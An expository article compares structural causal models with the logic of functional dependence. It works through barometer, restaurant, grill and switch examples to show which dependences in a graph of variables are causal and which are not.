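# Causal influence and functional dependence: which relations in a graph of variables are causal and which are only correlational

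## What are a structural causal model and a dependence model?

Causal influence and functional dependence are two relations between variables, the quantities that describe a system. A variable x has causal influence on y when changing x alone, with everything else that feeds into y held fixed, can change y. A variable y functionally depends on x when any two possible states of the system with the same value of x also have the same value of y. Causal influence is the subject of causal modeling, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Functional dependence comes from database theory, and since the 2000s logicians have built formal systems around it. The two relations are easy to confuse because both can be drawn as a graph whose points are variables and whose lines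 show which variables depend on which.

Two variables can depend on each other without either causing the other, as a barometer's reading and a storm do. Let P stand for air pressure, B for the barometer's reading and S for a storm. Each is 0 or 1, where 1 means low pressure for P, a low reading for B and a storm for S. Suppose that low pressure always causes both the low reading and the storm, and that nothing else causes either. An assignment gives every variable a value. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments, but only 000 and 111 can occur, with the values in the order P, B, S. Anyone who sees the reading can therefore tell with certainty whether there is a storm, but pushing the needle down would not cause one.

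### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a system by how each value comes about. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, a paper on how people revise their causal beliefs, set out the framework in its usual form. Factors outside the model fix the values of the exogenous variables. Every endogenous variable has a structural equation, also known as its mechanism, which is a function that yields the variable's value from the values of others. In the barometer case P is exogenous and there are two equations:

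B := P

S := P

The sign := has a direction, unlike plain equality. B := P means that the barometer gets its value from the pressure. Replacing it with P := B would give a different model, although the same pairs of values satisfy both equations.

*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) defines a solution as an assignment that satisfies all the structural equations together. The set of all solutions here is {000, 111}. Each value of P leads to exactly one solution, and this holds for every acyclic model, meaning one in which no chain of equations leads from a variable back to itself. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proves this by taking the variables in an order that puts causes before effects. All the inputs that matter to an equation then have values before it is evaluated, so it can give only one value.

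The causal graph has an arrow from w to v when v's equation uses w. A variable can appear in an equation without affecting the result, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill, with the equation Gas level := Gas connected × Gas knob. Adding "0 × Meat cooked" to the right-hand side changes nothing, and it would be absurd to conclude that the meat affects the gas. Makhija's definition excludes such cases by saying that the mechanism of v depends on w if, for at least one setting of the other inputs, changing w can change the value that the mechanism returns.

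The grill's flame follows the equation Flame := Gas level × Igniter. The gas level makes no difference to the flame unless someone presses the igniter, but that one case is enough for the graph to include an arrow from Gas level to Flame. The knob has no arrow to the flame because it does not appear in the flame's equation. It affects the flame indirectly, through the gas level.

In the barometer example, the test gives the arrows P → B and P → S, because changing P from 0 to 1 changes the result of both B's equation and S's equation from 0 to 1. There is no arrow from B to S, because changing B from 0 to 1 while P is held fixed doesn't change the result of S's equation, which stays at 0 when P is 0 and at 1 when P is 1. Makhija draws only endogenous variables as nodes, which would leave out P, so this graph follows Halpern and colleagues, who also draw exogenous ones.

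This last check used an input with P = 0 and B = 1, which occurs in no solution. That is legitimate because a mechanism is a function on all combinations of input values, including those that the other equations rule out, and this property accounts for much of the difference between the two frameworks.

The graph contains less information than the equations. For example, B := P describes a working barometer and B := 1 − P describes one with its scale upside down, but both have the same graph.

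An intervention, written do(B=1), replaces B's equation with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. If the pressure is 0, the altered model has the solution 010, meaning a low reading and no storm. This is not a solution of the original equations.

### Dependence models

A dependence model is a set of admissible assignments, with no equations or arrows. Keeping only the solutions of the equations gives the dependence model {000, 111}. The notion comes from *A Simple Logic of Functional Dependence* (Baltag and van Benthem, 2021). The full definition also includes a domain of objects that serve as values, and predicates that may hold of those objects, but the assignments alone determine the dependences.

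If every combination of values is admissible, the value of one variable gives no information about another. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, bases the whole approach on the idea that the assignments missing from a state space induce the correlations between its variables. In the barometer model, six of the eight possible assignments are missing.

Two assignments agree on a set of variables X when they give every variable in X the same value. Baltag and van Benthem use this to define local and global dependence. A variable y locally depends on X at an assignment s if every admissible assignment that agrees with s on X also agrees with s on y. The dependence is global if it holds locally at every admissible assignment. The notation for both is D_X y, which can be read as "X determines y".

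Their own illustration is a complete list of the restaurants in a small town, where each row is an assignment.

| Restaurant | Location | Price | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roma | Center | Moderate | Italian |
| Hasta La Pasta | Center | Cheap | Italian |
| Mama Makan | South | Moderate | Indonesian |
| Bunga Mawar | West | Cheap | Indonesian |
| Wilde Zwider | East | Expensive | Dutch |
| Greetje | West | Expensive | Dutch |

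The restaurant in the fifth row, Wilde Zwider, is expensive and serves Dutch food, as does Greetje, the only other expensive restaurant. So Food locally depends on Price at this row. Food does not globally depend on Price, because the two moderate restaurants serve different food, and so do the two cheap ones. Restaurant globally determines every other variable, since no name appears twice. Price and Location together determine Restaurant, though neither does so alone.

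A local dependence can also hold trivially, when a value appears in only one row. At the fifth row, Location determines the food, the price and the name because Wilde Zwider is the only restaurant in the East, so there is no other row with that location where they could differ.

In the barometer model, all dependences are global. The assignments 000 and 111 differ in every variable, so each of P, B and S determines the other two. The dependence graph, which records all functional dependences that hold in a model, therefore contains six relations between distinct single variables, while the causal graph has two arrows.

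This dependence is called "functional" because X globally determines y exactly when some function gives the value of y from the values of X at every admissible assignment. Such a function can look much like a structural equation, but the assignments fix it only for the values of X that occur in them. For example, the model {000, 111} gives a value for the storm as a function of P and B at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not at (0, 1), where the mechanism S := P does give one.

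The logician Jouko Väänänen introduced dependence atoms, formulas which state that one variable depends on another, in his dependence logic of 2007. *On Dependence Logic* (Galliani and Väänänen, 2013) explains why such a formula must be evaluated over a set of assignments, called a team. Under a single assignment, some function always takes the value of x to the value of y, so the claim that one exists is informative only over many assignments. Väänänen's atoms express global dependence. Baltag and van Benthem gave them a local reading, from which the global one follows by quantifying over all assignments.

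They also point out that the set of assignments can represent what someone knows. The admissible assignments are then the states compatible with that person's information, and D_X y means that learning the values of X would be enough to know y. This interpretation fits the barometer, which is useful because D_B S holds.

### The laws of dependence

D_X Y means that X determines every variable in Y. Three laws hold for functional dependence in every dependence model, both locally and globally.

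- Reflexivity: D_x x. Assignments that agree on x agree on x.
- Monotonicity: if D_X y and Z contains X, then D_Z y. Assignments that agree on all of Z agree in particular on X, and hence on y.
- Transitivity: if D_X Y and D_Y Z, then D_X Z. Agreement on X brings agreement on Y, which brings agreement on Z.

These laws go back, in a slightly different but equivalent form, to W. W. Armstrong's "Dependency Structures of Data Base Relationships" (1974). In a database, a functional dependency is normally a rule that the data must obey. *Disjunctions of Two Dependence Atoms* (2025) gives the example of a university table with columns for course, department and instructor, in which no course may belong to two departments. Armstrong asked which further rules follow from a given list of such rules, and found that they are exactly the ones that can be derived using the laws. Galliani and Väänänen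 recount that Väänänen learned of the link to his logic only in the fall of 2005, when Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him that database theorists already knew the kind of dependence behind it.

Galliani and Väänänen's proof that the laws suffice uses a table with only two rows. Suppose D_X y cannot be derived from some list of dependences. Give every variable that X can be derived to determine the value 0 in both rows, and give every other variable 0 in the first row and 1 in the second. The rows agree on X and differ on y, so D_X y fails. Every dependence on the list still holds. If all its inputs are 0 in both rows, then by transitivity so are its outputs. If some input differs between the rows, the dependence holds trivially, because it only constrains rows that agree on all its inputs.

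Baltag and van Benthem prove something stronger. Take any relation R between sets of variables and variables that obeys the three laws. Then there is a dependence model whose global dependences are exactly those in R, with none missing and none added. (A further construction makes all the local dependences coincide with R as well.)

To build the model, call a set of variables closed if it contains everything it determines under R. For each closed set C, admit one assignment, in which each variable inside C has its own name as its value and each variable outside C has a label for C. Two different assignments agree on X only if X lies inside both closed sets. If X determines y under R, then y also lies inside both, so the assignments agree on y. If X does not determine y under R, then the assignment for the set of everything X determines and the assignment for the set of all variables agree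 on X but differ on y.

This example applies the construction to a relation in which P determines B and S, and the only other dependences are those that follow from the laws. The relation has five closed sets, labeled here with numbers.

| Closed set | P | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, B, S | p | b | s |
| B, S | 1 | b | s |
| B | 2 | b | 2 |
| S | 3 | 3 | s |
| (empty) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No value of P repeats, so P determines B and S. B doesn't determine S, because the first and third rows have the same B but different values of S. S doesn't determine B either, because the first and fourth rows have the same S but different values of B. Even together, B and S don't determine P, because the first two rows have the same B and S but different values of P.

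So the laws do not require dependence to run both ways. It did in the original barometer example because the variables had only two values. If x has two values and determines y, and y is not constant, then the two values of x must go with two different values of y, so y also determines x. With only the values 0 and 1, y can therefore depend one way on a single variable x only if y never changes. Baltag and van Benthem note that on two-valued models, if x determines y and y determines z, then y determines x or z determines y. A chain x, y, z in which dependence runs strictly one way needs at least three values, and longer chains need more. Small binary examples are convenient, but they produce more dependences than examples with more values would.

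### Independence

Baltag and van Benthem define independence through the range of values that remain open. At the current assignment, y is independent of x if the values y takes in admissible assignments with the current value of x are the same as the values it takes anywhere in the model. The current value of x then rules out no values of y. It is not enough that x fails to determine y, because the value of x may still rule out some values of y.

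Roma, the first row of the restaurant table, has a moderate price, and moderate restaurants serve Italian or Indonesian food. Price does not determine Food here because two kinds remain possible, but Food is not independent of Price either, because a moderate price rules out Dutch.

If y has at least two possible values, independence is a stronger condition than the absence of dependence. If x determined y at some assignment, only one value of y would remain there, but independence requires all of them to remain. So y cannot both depend on x and be independent of it, though Roma shows that it can do neither. A variable with only one possible value both depends on everything and is independent of everything, including itself.

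Local independence need not be mutual. Suppose the admissible pairs of values for x and y are 00, 01 and 10, and the actual pair is 01. Given x = 0, y can be 0 or 1, so y is locally independent of x, but given y = 1, x can only be 0, so x is not locally independent of y. If y is independent of x at every admissible assignment, then every value of x occurs with every value of y, so x is also independent of y. Van Benthem treats independence and functional dependence as opposite ends of a spectrum, with many grades of partial correlation between them.

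### The comparison of 2021

Baltag and van Benthem discuss causality in one short passage of their paper, without proofs or worked examples, so their claims are best treated as claims to test. They first claim that a causal graph links variables and so limits which joint values can occur, and that the same kind of limit creates dependences in a set of assignments. They also claim that a formula about dependence can express one common notion of causal influence.

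They do not think the two frameworks match one to one, however. Not every relation in a dependence graph is causal, and one must decide separately which ones are. A causal graph also does not determine a single dependence model, because it is a schema that many such models fit. They see an obvious counterpart to interventions in updates that fix a variable's value by discarding the assignments that give it a different value. But they allow that causal dependence may involve something more than their logic can capture.

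## How does a causal graph limit joint values, and why does it fit many models?

Baltag and van Benthem claim that a causal graph limits joint values and that it fits many dependence models. Both claims can hold because the graph shows only which variables each equation may use. The equations exclude assignments, and the remaining solution set serves as the dependence model.

### Equations exclude assignments

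In the barometer model, the equation B := P excludes the four assignments in which B differs from P: 010, 011, 100 and 101. The equation S := P then excludes 001 and 110, which leaves 000 and 111.

The gas grill in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the same effect on a larger scale. It has equations for the gas level and the flame, and a third, Meat cooked := Flame × Meat on. Three of its seven variables have two values and four have four values, so there are 2,048 assignments. For any given inputs, each equation allows only one of its variable's four values. The three equations therefore cut the number of assignments by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4, to 32. This equals the number of ways to set the four exogenous variables (the gas connection, the knob, the igniter and whether the meat is on), as it must in an acyclic model.

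The equations determine which assignments of values are possible. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2012) describes a forest fire F with two possible sources, lightning L and an arsonist's match M. If either source is enough, the equation is F := max(L, M), which for the values 0 and 1 is the same as L OR M. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is F := min(L, M), or L AND M. The OR equation rules out the assignment in which the arsonist drops a match, there is no lightning and no fire starts, but the AND equation allows it. Both models have the same graph, with one arrow from L to F and one from M to F.

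The solution set does not preserve the direction of the equations. Dechter points out in *Directed Constraint Networks* that constraints specify only which values are compatible, and that compatibility is symmetrical, whereas causal models use directed links. As a constraint, the set {000, 111} shows that a low reading and a storm go together, but not where either value comes from.

### What the graph excludes without its equations

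A graph alone excludes no assignment. Given any acyclic graph whose variables each have at least two values, and any assignment a, we can write an equation for each endogenous variable that returns its value in a when all its inputs have their values in a, and some other value otherwise. Then a satisfies every equation. The model also uses every arrow, because changing any one input from its value in a changes the result. In the running graph, with arrows from P to B and from P to S, normal pressure with a low reading and no storm (010) is a solution of a model in which the barometer's scale is upside down, so that B := 1 − P.

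So Baltag and van Benthem's claim that causal graphs restrict joint values is true of a graph together with its equations. In a weaker sense, it is also true of the graph alone, because some sets of assignments cannot be the solution set of any model of the graph. Every model of the running graph has exactly two solutions, one with P = 0 and one with P = 1, so {000, 011} cannot be its solution set.

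The possible solution sets also depend on the arrows. In the chain P → B → S, S is a function of B alone, so if the reading B is the same in both solutions, the storm variable S must be the same too. The chain therefore cannot produce the set {000, 101}, in which B stays at 0 while S follows P. The running graph can, with B := 0 and S := P. The running graph can produce 16 solution sets, and the chain can produce only 12 of these, because it excludes the four in which B is constant and S varies.

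These limits come from the missing arrows. If S's equation could use both P and B, it could be any of 16 functions, because each of the four combinations of inputs could give 0 or 1. Without an arrow from B to S, only four functions remain: the constant 0, the constant 1, P and 1 − P.

With more variables the reduction is far greater. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a doctor who considers headaches and four possible influences on them, each with two values. The four influences have 16 joint settings, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible equations for headaches, and 2^80 possible sets of equations for all five variables. A graph that gives headaches only two inputs leaves 2^4 = 16 equations for it. Halpern and Hitchcock use this reduction to argue that people could plausibly carry causal models in their heads. Tables of the equations for n two-valued variables need up to n × 2^(n−1) entries,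 but at most n × 2^k if no variable has more than k inputs. For 50 variables with at most three inputs each, that is at most 400 entries instead of up to 50 × 2^49.

### Arrows that a model may use and arrows that it does use

An arrow from one variable to another can mean either that the second variable's equation may use the first or that it does. Makhija separates these meanings by treating a causal model as a graph paired with a family of mechanisms. The model is compatible if every dependence in the mechanisms appears as an arrow in the graph, and exact if the graph also has no other arrows. A compatible model is not exact if, for example, its graph has an arrow from A to B but B's mechanism does not use A.

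The distinction carries over to graphs that include exogenous variables. In the running graph, B and S can each be any of the four functions of P, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 compatible models. Two of the four functions, P and 1 − P, use the arrow, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the models are exact. The 16 models fall into four groups according to the arrows they use.

| Arrows in use | Models | Example of a solution set | Dependences between distinct single variables |
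|---|---|---|---|
| P → B and P → S | 4 | 000, 111 | Each variable determines the other two |
| Only P → B | 4 | 000, 110 | P and B determine each other, and both determine S |
| Only P → S | 4 | 000, 101 | P and S determine each other, and both determine B |
| None | 4 | 000, 100 | P determines B and S, which determine each other |

The dependences in the bottom row hold trivially because B and S are constant. Each of the four groups has a different dependence graph, although all 16 models are compatible with the same causal graph.

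The four exact models have the same dependence graph but different solution sets, which are {000, 111}, {001, 110}, {010, 101} and {011, 100}. Each of the eight assignments is a solution of exactly one model, so someone who knows that both arrows are in use can work out both equations from a single day's pressure, reading and weather.

For models with probabilities, a similar condition called *causal minimality* requires that no variable be probabilistically independent of one of its inputs given its other inputs. If this condition fails, *Shaking the causal tree* (2022) calls one of the edges "inactive". This test is stricter than Makhija's. Suppose that B := P as before, but S := P AND B, so that a storm needs both low pressure and a low reading. By Makhija's definition, this model uses the arrow from B to S, because with P held at 1, changing B from 1 to 0 changes the result of S's equation.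 But B always equals P in the solutions, so once P is given, B carries no further information about S and the arrow counts as inactive.

### One graph, all arrows in use, different dependences

Unused arrows are not the only reason why a causal graph fails to fix a dependence graph. The four exact barometer models agree on all dependences only because P has two values. Let P be 0 for normal pressure, 1 for low and 2 for very low, while B and S keep their two values. Suppose that a storm comes whenever the pressure is at least low, but that an insensitive barometer reacts only to very low pressure:

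S := 1 if P ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

B := 1 if P = 2, and 0 otherwise

The solutions are 000, 101 and 211. The reading no longer determines whether there is a storm, because B = 0 occurs with both S = 0 and S = 1. S does not determine B either, because S = 1 occurs with both readings. Some local dependence remains. At 211 the low reading guarantees a storm, and at 000 the absence of a storm guarantees a normal reading. Together, B and S determine P, because each solution has a different pair of values for them.

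With a barometer that reacts as soon as the pressure is low, B has the same equation as S, and the solutions are 000, 111 and 211. B and S again determine each other, but even together they do not determine P, because their values are the same at low and very low pressure.

All other exact models of this kind behave like one of these two. A non-constant function from three pressures to two values gives one pressure its own value and the other two pressures the same value. There are six such functions, two for each choice of the pressure with its own value, so there are 36 exact models. In 12 of them, that pressure is the same for B and S, and B and S determine each other but not P. In the other 24, it differs, and neither B nor S determines the other, but together they determine P. So even with the ranges fixed and every arrow in use, one causal graph has two possible dependence graphs.

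The same point holds for a variable with two inputs, even without a third value. Let x and w be exogenous, with all four combinations possible, and let y be their only effect. The equation y := x AND w sets y to 1 only if both inputs are 1, while y := x XOR w ("exclusive or") sets y to 1 only if exactly one input is 1.

| x | w | x AND w | x XOR w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
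| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, x and w determine y. Under XOR, x and y also determine w, because for either value of x, the two values of w give different values of y. By the same reasoning, w and y determine x. Under AND, x and y don't determine w, because w can be 0 or 1 when x and y are both 0. The dependence D_{x,y} w therefore comes from the XOR equation, and we can't infer it from the arrows alone.

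Of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, two are constant, four depend on only one input, and ten depend on both. Among those ten, only XOR and its negation let the input x and the output y determine the other input, w. The other eight give one of their results for a single combination of inputs, as AND and OR do, so for some value of x, w makes no difference. Both forest-fire models are in this group. They have different solution sets but the same global dependences, and only their local dependences differ. When there is no fire, the OR equation implies that there was neither lightning nor a match, while the AND equation allows three combinations of the two.

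The choice between AND and XOR can also determine whether a variable changes at all. Makhija gives an example with the equations B := A and Y := A XOR B, where A can be 0 or 1. Every arrow represents a functional dependence, but B always equals A, so the two influences on Y cancel and Y is always 0. Replacing XOR with AND leaves the graph unchanged, but Y then always equals A.

### What all models of one graph share

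In every model of a graph, a variable's full set of inputs, including exogenous ones, determines its value. If two solutions agree on all the inputs of v, then v's equation returns the same result in both. This holds for any function, even one that ignores some of the inputs.

In terms of dependence, a causal graph is a list of rules of the kind Armstrong studied in databases, with one rule for each endogenous variable. Further dependences follow from these rules by Armstrong's three laws. For example, in the chain P → B → S, P determines B and B determines S, so P determines S by transitivity. In any acyclic graph, the exogenous variables together determine all the others.

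No other dependence holds in all models of an acyclic graph. Suppose D_X y does not follow from the rules and the laws. Call a variable "tied" if its dependence on X does follow from them, and "loose" otherwise, so y is loose. Every loose endogenous variable has at least one loose input, because if all its inputs were tied, it would be tied too. Let each loose endogenous variable copy one of its loose inputs, and let each tied endogenous variable be the constant 0. If all exogenous variables are 0, every variable is 0. If the loose exogenous variables are 1 and the tied ones are 0, every loose variable is 1 and every tied variable is 0. These two solutions agree on X but differ on y, so D_X y fails in this model.

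That construction leaves some arrows unused, but adding a third value, 2, fixes this. Every equation now returns 2 if any of its inputs is 2, and otherwise works as before. The model then uses every arrow, since changing any input from 0 to 2 can change the result from 0 to 2. The two solutions contain no 2, so they remain solutions. With only two values, this fix is not always possible. In all four exact barometer models, B determines P, although this does not follow from the rules for the graph.

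All models that fit a graph also share a constraint on the effects of interventions. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) states this as a principle called the "exclusion restriction": once an intervention has set all of a variable's inputs, also setting other variables does not change its value. In the running graph, P is the only input of S, so setting P to 1 gives S the same value whether B is also set to 0 or to 1.

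The solution set alone does not determine this. The chain with B := P and S := B has the same solutions as the barometer model, 000 and 111, but setting P to 1 and B to 0 gives S = 0 in the chain and S = 1 in the barometer model. No dependence in the solution set can reveal this difference, because the set has no solution with P = 1 and B = 0.

### How many graphs fit one solution set?

The chain already shows that one graph can fit several dependence models and one dependence model can fit several graphs. We can count these matches for the set {000, 111} if we assume that the graph is acyclic, that P, B and S are the only variables, that every root (a variable without an incoming arrow) takes both values freely, and that the model uses every arrow.

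Of the 25 acyclic graphs on three labeled variables, ten have more than one root: the graph with no arrows, the six with a single arrow, and the three in which two unconnected variables point to the third. Two free roots have four joint settings, and each gives a different solution, so none of these ten graphs can produce a set of only two assignments.

The other 15 graphs have one root, and all of them can produce {000, 111}. Nine are trees, in which no variable has more than one input. Three of the trees are forks, where one variable points to the other two, and six are chains. A tree produces this set if every endogenous variable copies its input. The remaining six graphs are triangles, in which x points to y and both point to z. They produce the same set with y := x and z := x AND y, which uses both inputs of z. OR works as well as AND.

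The table counts how these graphs connect the barometer and the storm.

| Shape | Graphs | With B → S | With S → B | No arrow between B and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The graph that matches what people know about barometers is one of the three in the last column. The two assignments give no reason to prefer it to the six graphs in which the reading causes the storm. Different graphs can also fit the same probabilities, and a set of equations can allow several causal directions if nobody has assigned one.

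Even a large table of data can fit a model whose arrows don't represent causes. In the table of restaurants, the name determines the location, the price and the food. If we draw an arrow from Restaurant to each of the other three variables, and let each equation give the value listed for that name, the model's solution set is exactly the table. The same construction works whenever one variable determines all the others, so it is no evidence that a restaurant's name causes its prices.

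Some dependence models fit no acyclic graph on their own variables. Suppose x and y have two values each and the admissible pairs are 00, 01 and 10. A graph with one free root gives two solutions and a graph with two free roots gives four, so no graph on x and y gives three. Getting three requires a variable from outside the model, for instance a u with three values, one for each pair, and arrows to both x and y.

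### Equations that form a cycle

All these counts assume that the model has exactly one solution for each setting of its exogenous variables. An acyclic model always does, but a model with a cycle may have several solutions or none. Suppose that Ann goes to a party exactly if Bob goes, and Bob goes exactly if Ann does. With x for Ann and y for Bob, the equations are x := y and y := x. They have two solutions, 00 (neither goes) and 11 (both go), and the model doesn't determine which one occurs. If Ann instead wants to avoid Bob while Bob still follows Ann, the equations are x := NOT y and y := x. Substituting the second into the first gives x = NOT x, which has no solution.

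The graph is the same in both cases, with an arrow each way. When x and y each have two values, it has four exact models. The model where both people follow and the model where both avoid have two solutions each, and the other two models have none. With more values, a cycle can have exactly one solution. For example, suppose x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, with x := y, and y is 1 if x is 2 and 0 otherwise. Only x = y = 0 satisfies both equations.

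Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, develop a general theory of such models, which scientists need for systems with feedback. One of their examples has an exogenous number e and the equations

x₁ := x₂ − x₂² + e²

x₂ := x₁

Substituting x₁ for x₂ gives x₁² = e², so when e ≠ 0 there are two solutions, x₁ = x₂ = e and x₁ = x₂ = −e. Deleting the term −x₂² leaves the graph unchanged, but the equations then have no solution unless e = 0.

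Interventions can also destroy or restore solutions. Bongers and colleagues give a model with three variables and three random disturbances:

x₁ := x₂ + e₁

x₂ := x₁ + x₃ + e₂

x₃ := −x₁ + e₃

In the equation for x₂, x₃ cancels x₁, so x₂ = e₂ + e₃ and the other two values follow. Setting x₃ to 1 removes the cancellation. The equations for x₁ and x₂ then imply e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero for the disturbances in the example. Setting x₂ to 1 as well breaks the cycle and restores a solution. For this reason, Bongers and colleagues define a model by its equations and treat the solutions separately, so that an intervention is well defined even if no solution remains.

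A variable can appear on both sides of its own equation without creating a real cycle. For example, x := −x + e has the same solution as x := e/2. Bongers and colleagues treat these equations as equivalent, and they don't count a variable as an input if an equivalent equation omits it, so x is not an input of itself here.

In cyclic models, a variable's inputs still determine it, because the proof uses only one equation at a time. But the exogenous variables need not determine the rest. Ann and Bob's model has no exogenous variables, yet it has two possible outcomes when they follow each other. When Ann avoids Bob, the solution set is empty, so every global dependence holds trivially because no two assignments can violate it. Allowing cycles also increases the number of graphs that fit a given set of assignments. The equations P := S, B := P and S := B form a loop with no root, and their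 solutions are 000 and 111, which 15 acyclic graphs can also produce.

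## Which relations in a dependence graph are not causal?

In the barometer model, the air pressure P drives both the barometer's reading B and the storm S. Six dependences hold between distinct single variables in this model, but only two are causal.

| Dependence | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| D_P B | The pressure determines the reading | Causal |
| D_P S | The pressure determines the storm | Causal |
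| D_B P | The reading determines the pressure | Reversed arrow |
| D_S P | The storm determines the pressure | Reversed arrow |
| D_B S | The reading determines the storm | Common cause |
| D_S B | The storm determines the reading | Common cause |

A dependence can run against an arrow when the equation is invertible. For example, B := P gives a different barometer reading B for each pressure P, so we can infer the pressure from the reading. But P is exogenous, so no equation determines it from B, and moving the needle doesn't change the pressure.

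The two dependences between B and S follow from the others by transitivity, since the reading determines the pressure and the pressure determines the storm. They can also hold without any reversed arrow. In the model with three levels of pressure and a barometer that reacts as soon as the pressure is low, the reading determines the storm but not the pressure.

If we knew that the model was acyclic, we could tell that at least half of the six dependences are not causal, even without the equations. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) counts one variable as affecting another if, for some setting of other variables, changing the first changes the second. One of the paper's axioms implies that in an acyclic model at most one of any two variables affects the other. The six dependences form three mutual pairs, so at most three can be causal, even counting indirect effects. A chain such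 as P → B → S has three, because P also affects S through B.

### Dependences that the laws add

The full dependence graph contains 21 relations, many more than the table. The assignments 000 and 111 differ in every variable, so each of the seven non-empty sets of variables determines each of the three variables. Two of the 21 relations match an equation.

Because functional dependence is monotonic, a set of variables that determines S still determines it when irrelevant variables are added. P determines the storm S, so P and the reading B together also determine it, as do P and the price of fish, even though the storm's equation uses neither the reading nor the price of fish.

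Because dependence is transitive, indirect causes look direct. Suppose an alarm R goes off when the reading is low, so that R := B. Then the pressure P determines R, and D_P R has the same form as D_B R. But the pressure causes the alarm only through the needle, so if someone holds the needle still, a change in pressure no longer affects the alarm.

Every variable determines a constant, so if the needle is stuck (B := 0), the storm determines the reading. Baltag and van Benthem express B's constancy as D_∅ B, which means that the empty set of variables determines B. By monotonicity, every other set does too.

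Variables tied by definition, such as a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit, also determine each other without either causing the other. Dependence is meant to be broad enough to include such cases. Van Benthem applies it to questions, where the answer to one can settle another, and to supervenience in philosophy, such as the idea that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in their facts.

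### Selection

Two switches, x and w, control the light y on a staircase. The light is on when the switches are in different positions, so y := x XOR w. All four combinations of positions occur, and the position of one switch gives no information about the other. If we keep only the cases in which the light is off, the remaining positions are 00 and 11, so x and w determine each other. But neither switch moves the other, and they need not have a common cause.

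Deleting assignments never destroys a dependence, because D_X y is a claim about all pairs of admissible assignments and deletion only removes pairs. But it can create new dependences. Baltag and van Benthem give the example of two statements p and q whose truth values are unknown and unrelated. Someone who learns that p is true exactly when q is true can then infer the truth value of either one from the other. They consider these new dependences useful when the assignments represent a person's information. When the assignments represent the possible states of a process, they hold that changing the dependences creates a new process and needs some other motivation. In the staircase example, the new dependence is a property of the sample, since the wiring has not changed.

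Selection creates more dependence under some equations than others. If the light needs both switches up, so that y := x AND w, selecting the cases where it is off leaves 00, 01 and 10. In these cases, neither switch globally determines the other, but if one is up, the other must be down.

### Causal influence and the three laws

Causal influence, as the arrows represent it, obeys none of the three laws that dependence obeys, even though one might expect the causal relations to be what remains of the dependence graph after removing the others.

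Every variable determines itself, but this reflexive dependence is not causal. In Halpern's models, a variable's equation takes only other variables as inputs. *A Calculus for Causal Relevance* (Bonet, 2001) uses a formal language for claims that one set of variables has no influence on another. The two sets must be disjoint, so the language cannot express a claim about whether a variable influences itself. Setting x does change x, but that change comes from the intervention, not from a mechanism in the model.

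Under monotonicity, if a set of variables influences y, so does any larger set that contains it. This fails if "X influences y" means that every member of X influences y. For example, P influences S, but not every variable in {P, B} does. Monotonicity holds if "X influences y" instead means that changing the members of X together can change y. Bonet has an equivalent axiom, that if a set has no influence, neither does any part of it.

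Causal influence, in the sense of an arrow, is not transitive. In the alarm example, P influences B and B influences R, but there is no arrow from P to R, because changing P while holding B fixed does not change R.

The law still fails if we count indirect effects, such as P's effect on R, and say that x affects y whenever setting x can change y by any route. Makhija's example of cancellation, with B := A and Y := A XOR B, shows this. The table gives the value of Y.

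| | B follows its equation | B held at 0 | B held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting A changes B, and in every row, moving B from 0 to 1 changes Y. A also has its own arrow to Y, since changing A with B held fixed changes Y. When B is not held fixed, setting A never changes Y, because its direct influence and its influence through B cancel exactly.

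Y is constant in this model, so A determines Y. The model also has an arrow from A to Y, but the match is a coincidence, because replacing Y's equation with Y := 0 would remove the arrow and A would still determine Y.

Cancellation may also occur outside logic puzzles. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses a case from Hesslow (1976), in which birth control pills (X) can affect the risk of thrombosis (Y) directly but also reduce the chance of pregnancy (Z), which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If Z := αX, Y := βZ − γX and γ = αβ, then Y = αβX − αβX = 0. The two effects must balance exactly, which is a stricter condition for real quantities than for two-valued variables.

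The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* handles such cases by distinguishing total causes from direct causes. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y. It is a direct cause if some intervention on X changes Y while other interventions hold all remaining variables fixed. In Makhija's model, A is a direct cause of Y but not a total one.

Total causation can fail to be transitive even without a direct arrow from the first variable to the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a lamp with two bulbs and a switch that sends the power to the left or the right one. Flipping the switch to the right causes the right bulb to light up, and the right bulb lights the room, but flipping the switch does not seem to cause the room to be lit. As equations, with p for power and f for the switch being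 set to the right:

Left := p AND NOT f

Right := p AND f

Room := Left OR Right

Room equals p in every solution, whatever the switch does, so f does not affect the room, even though f affects the right bulb and the right bulb affects the room.

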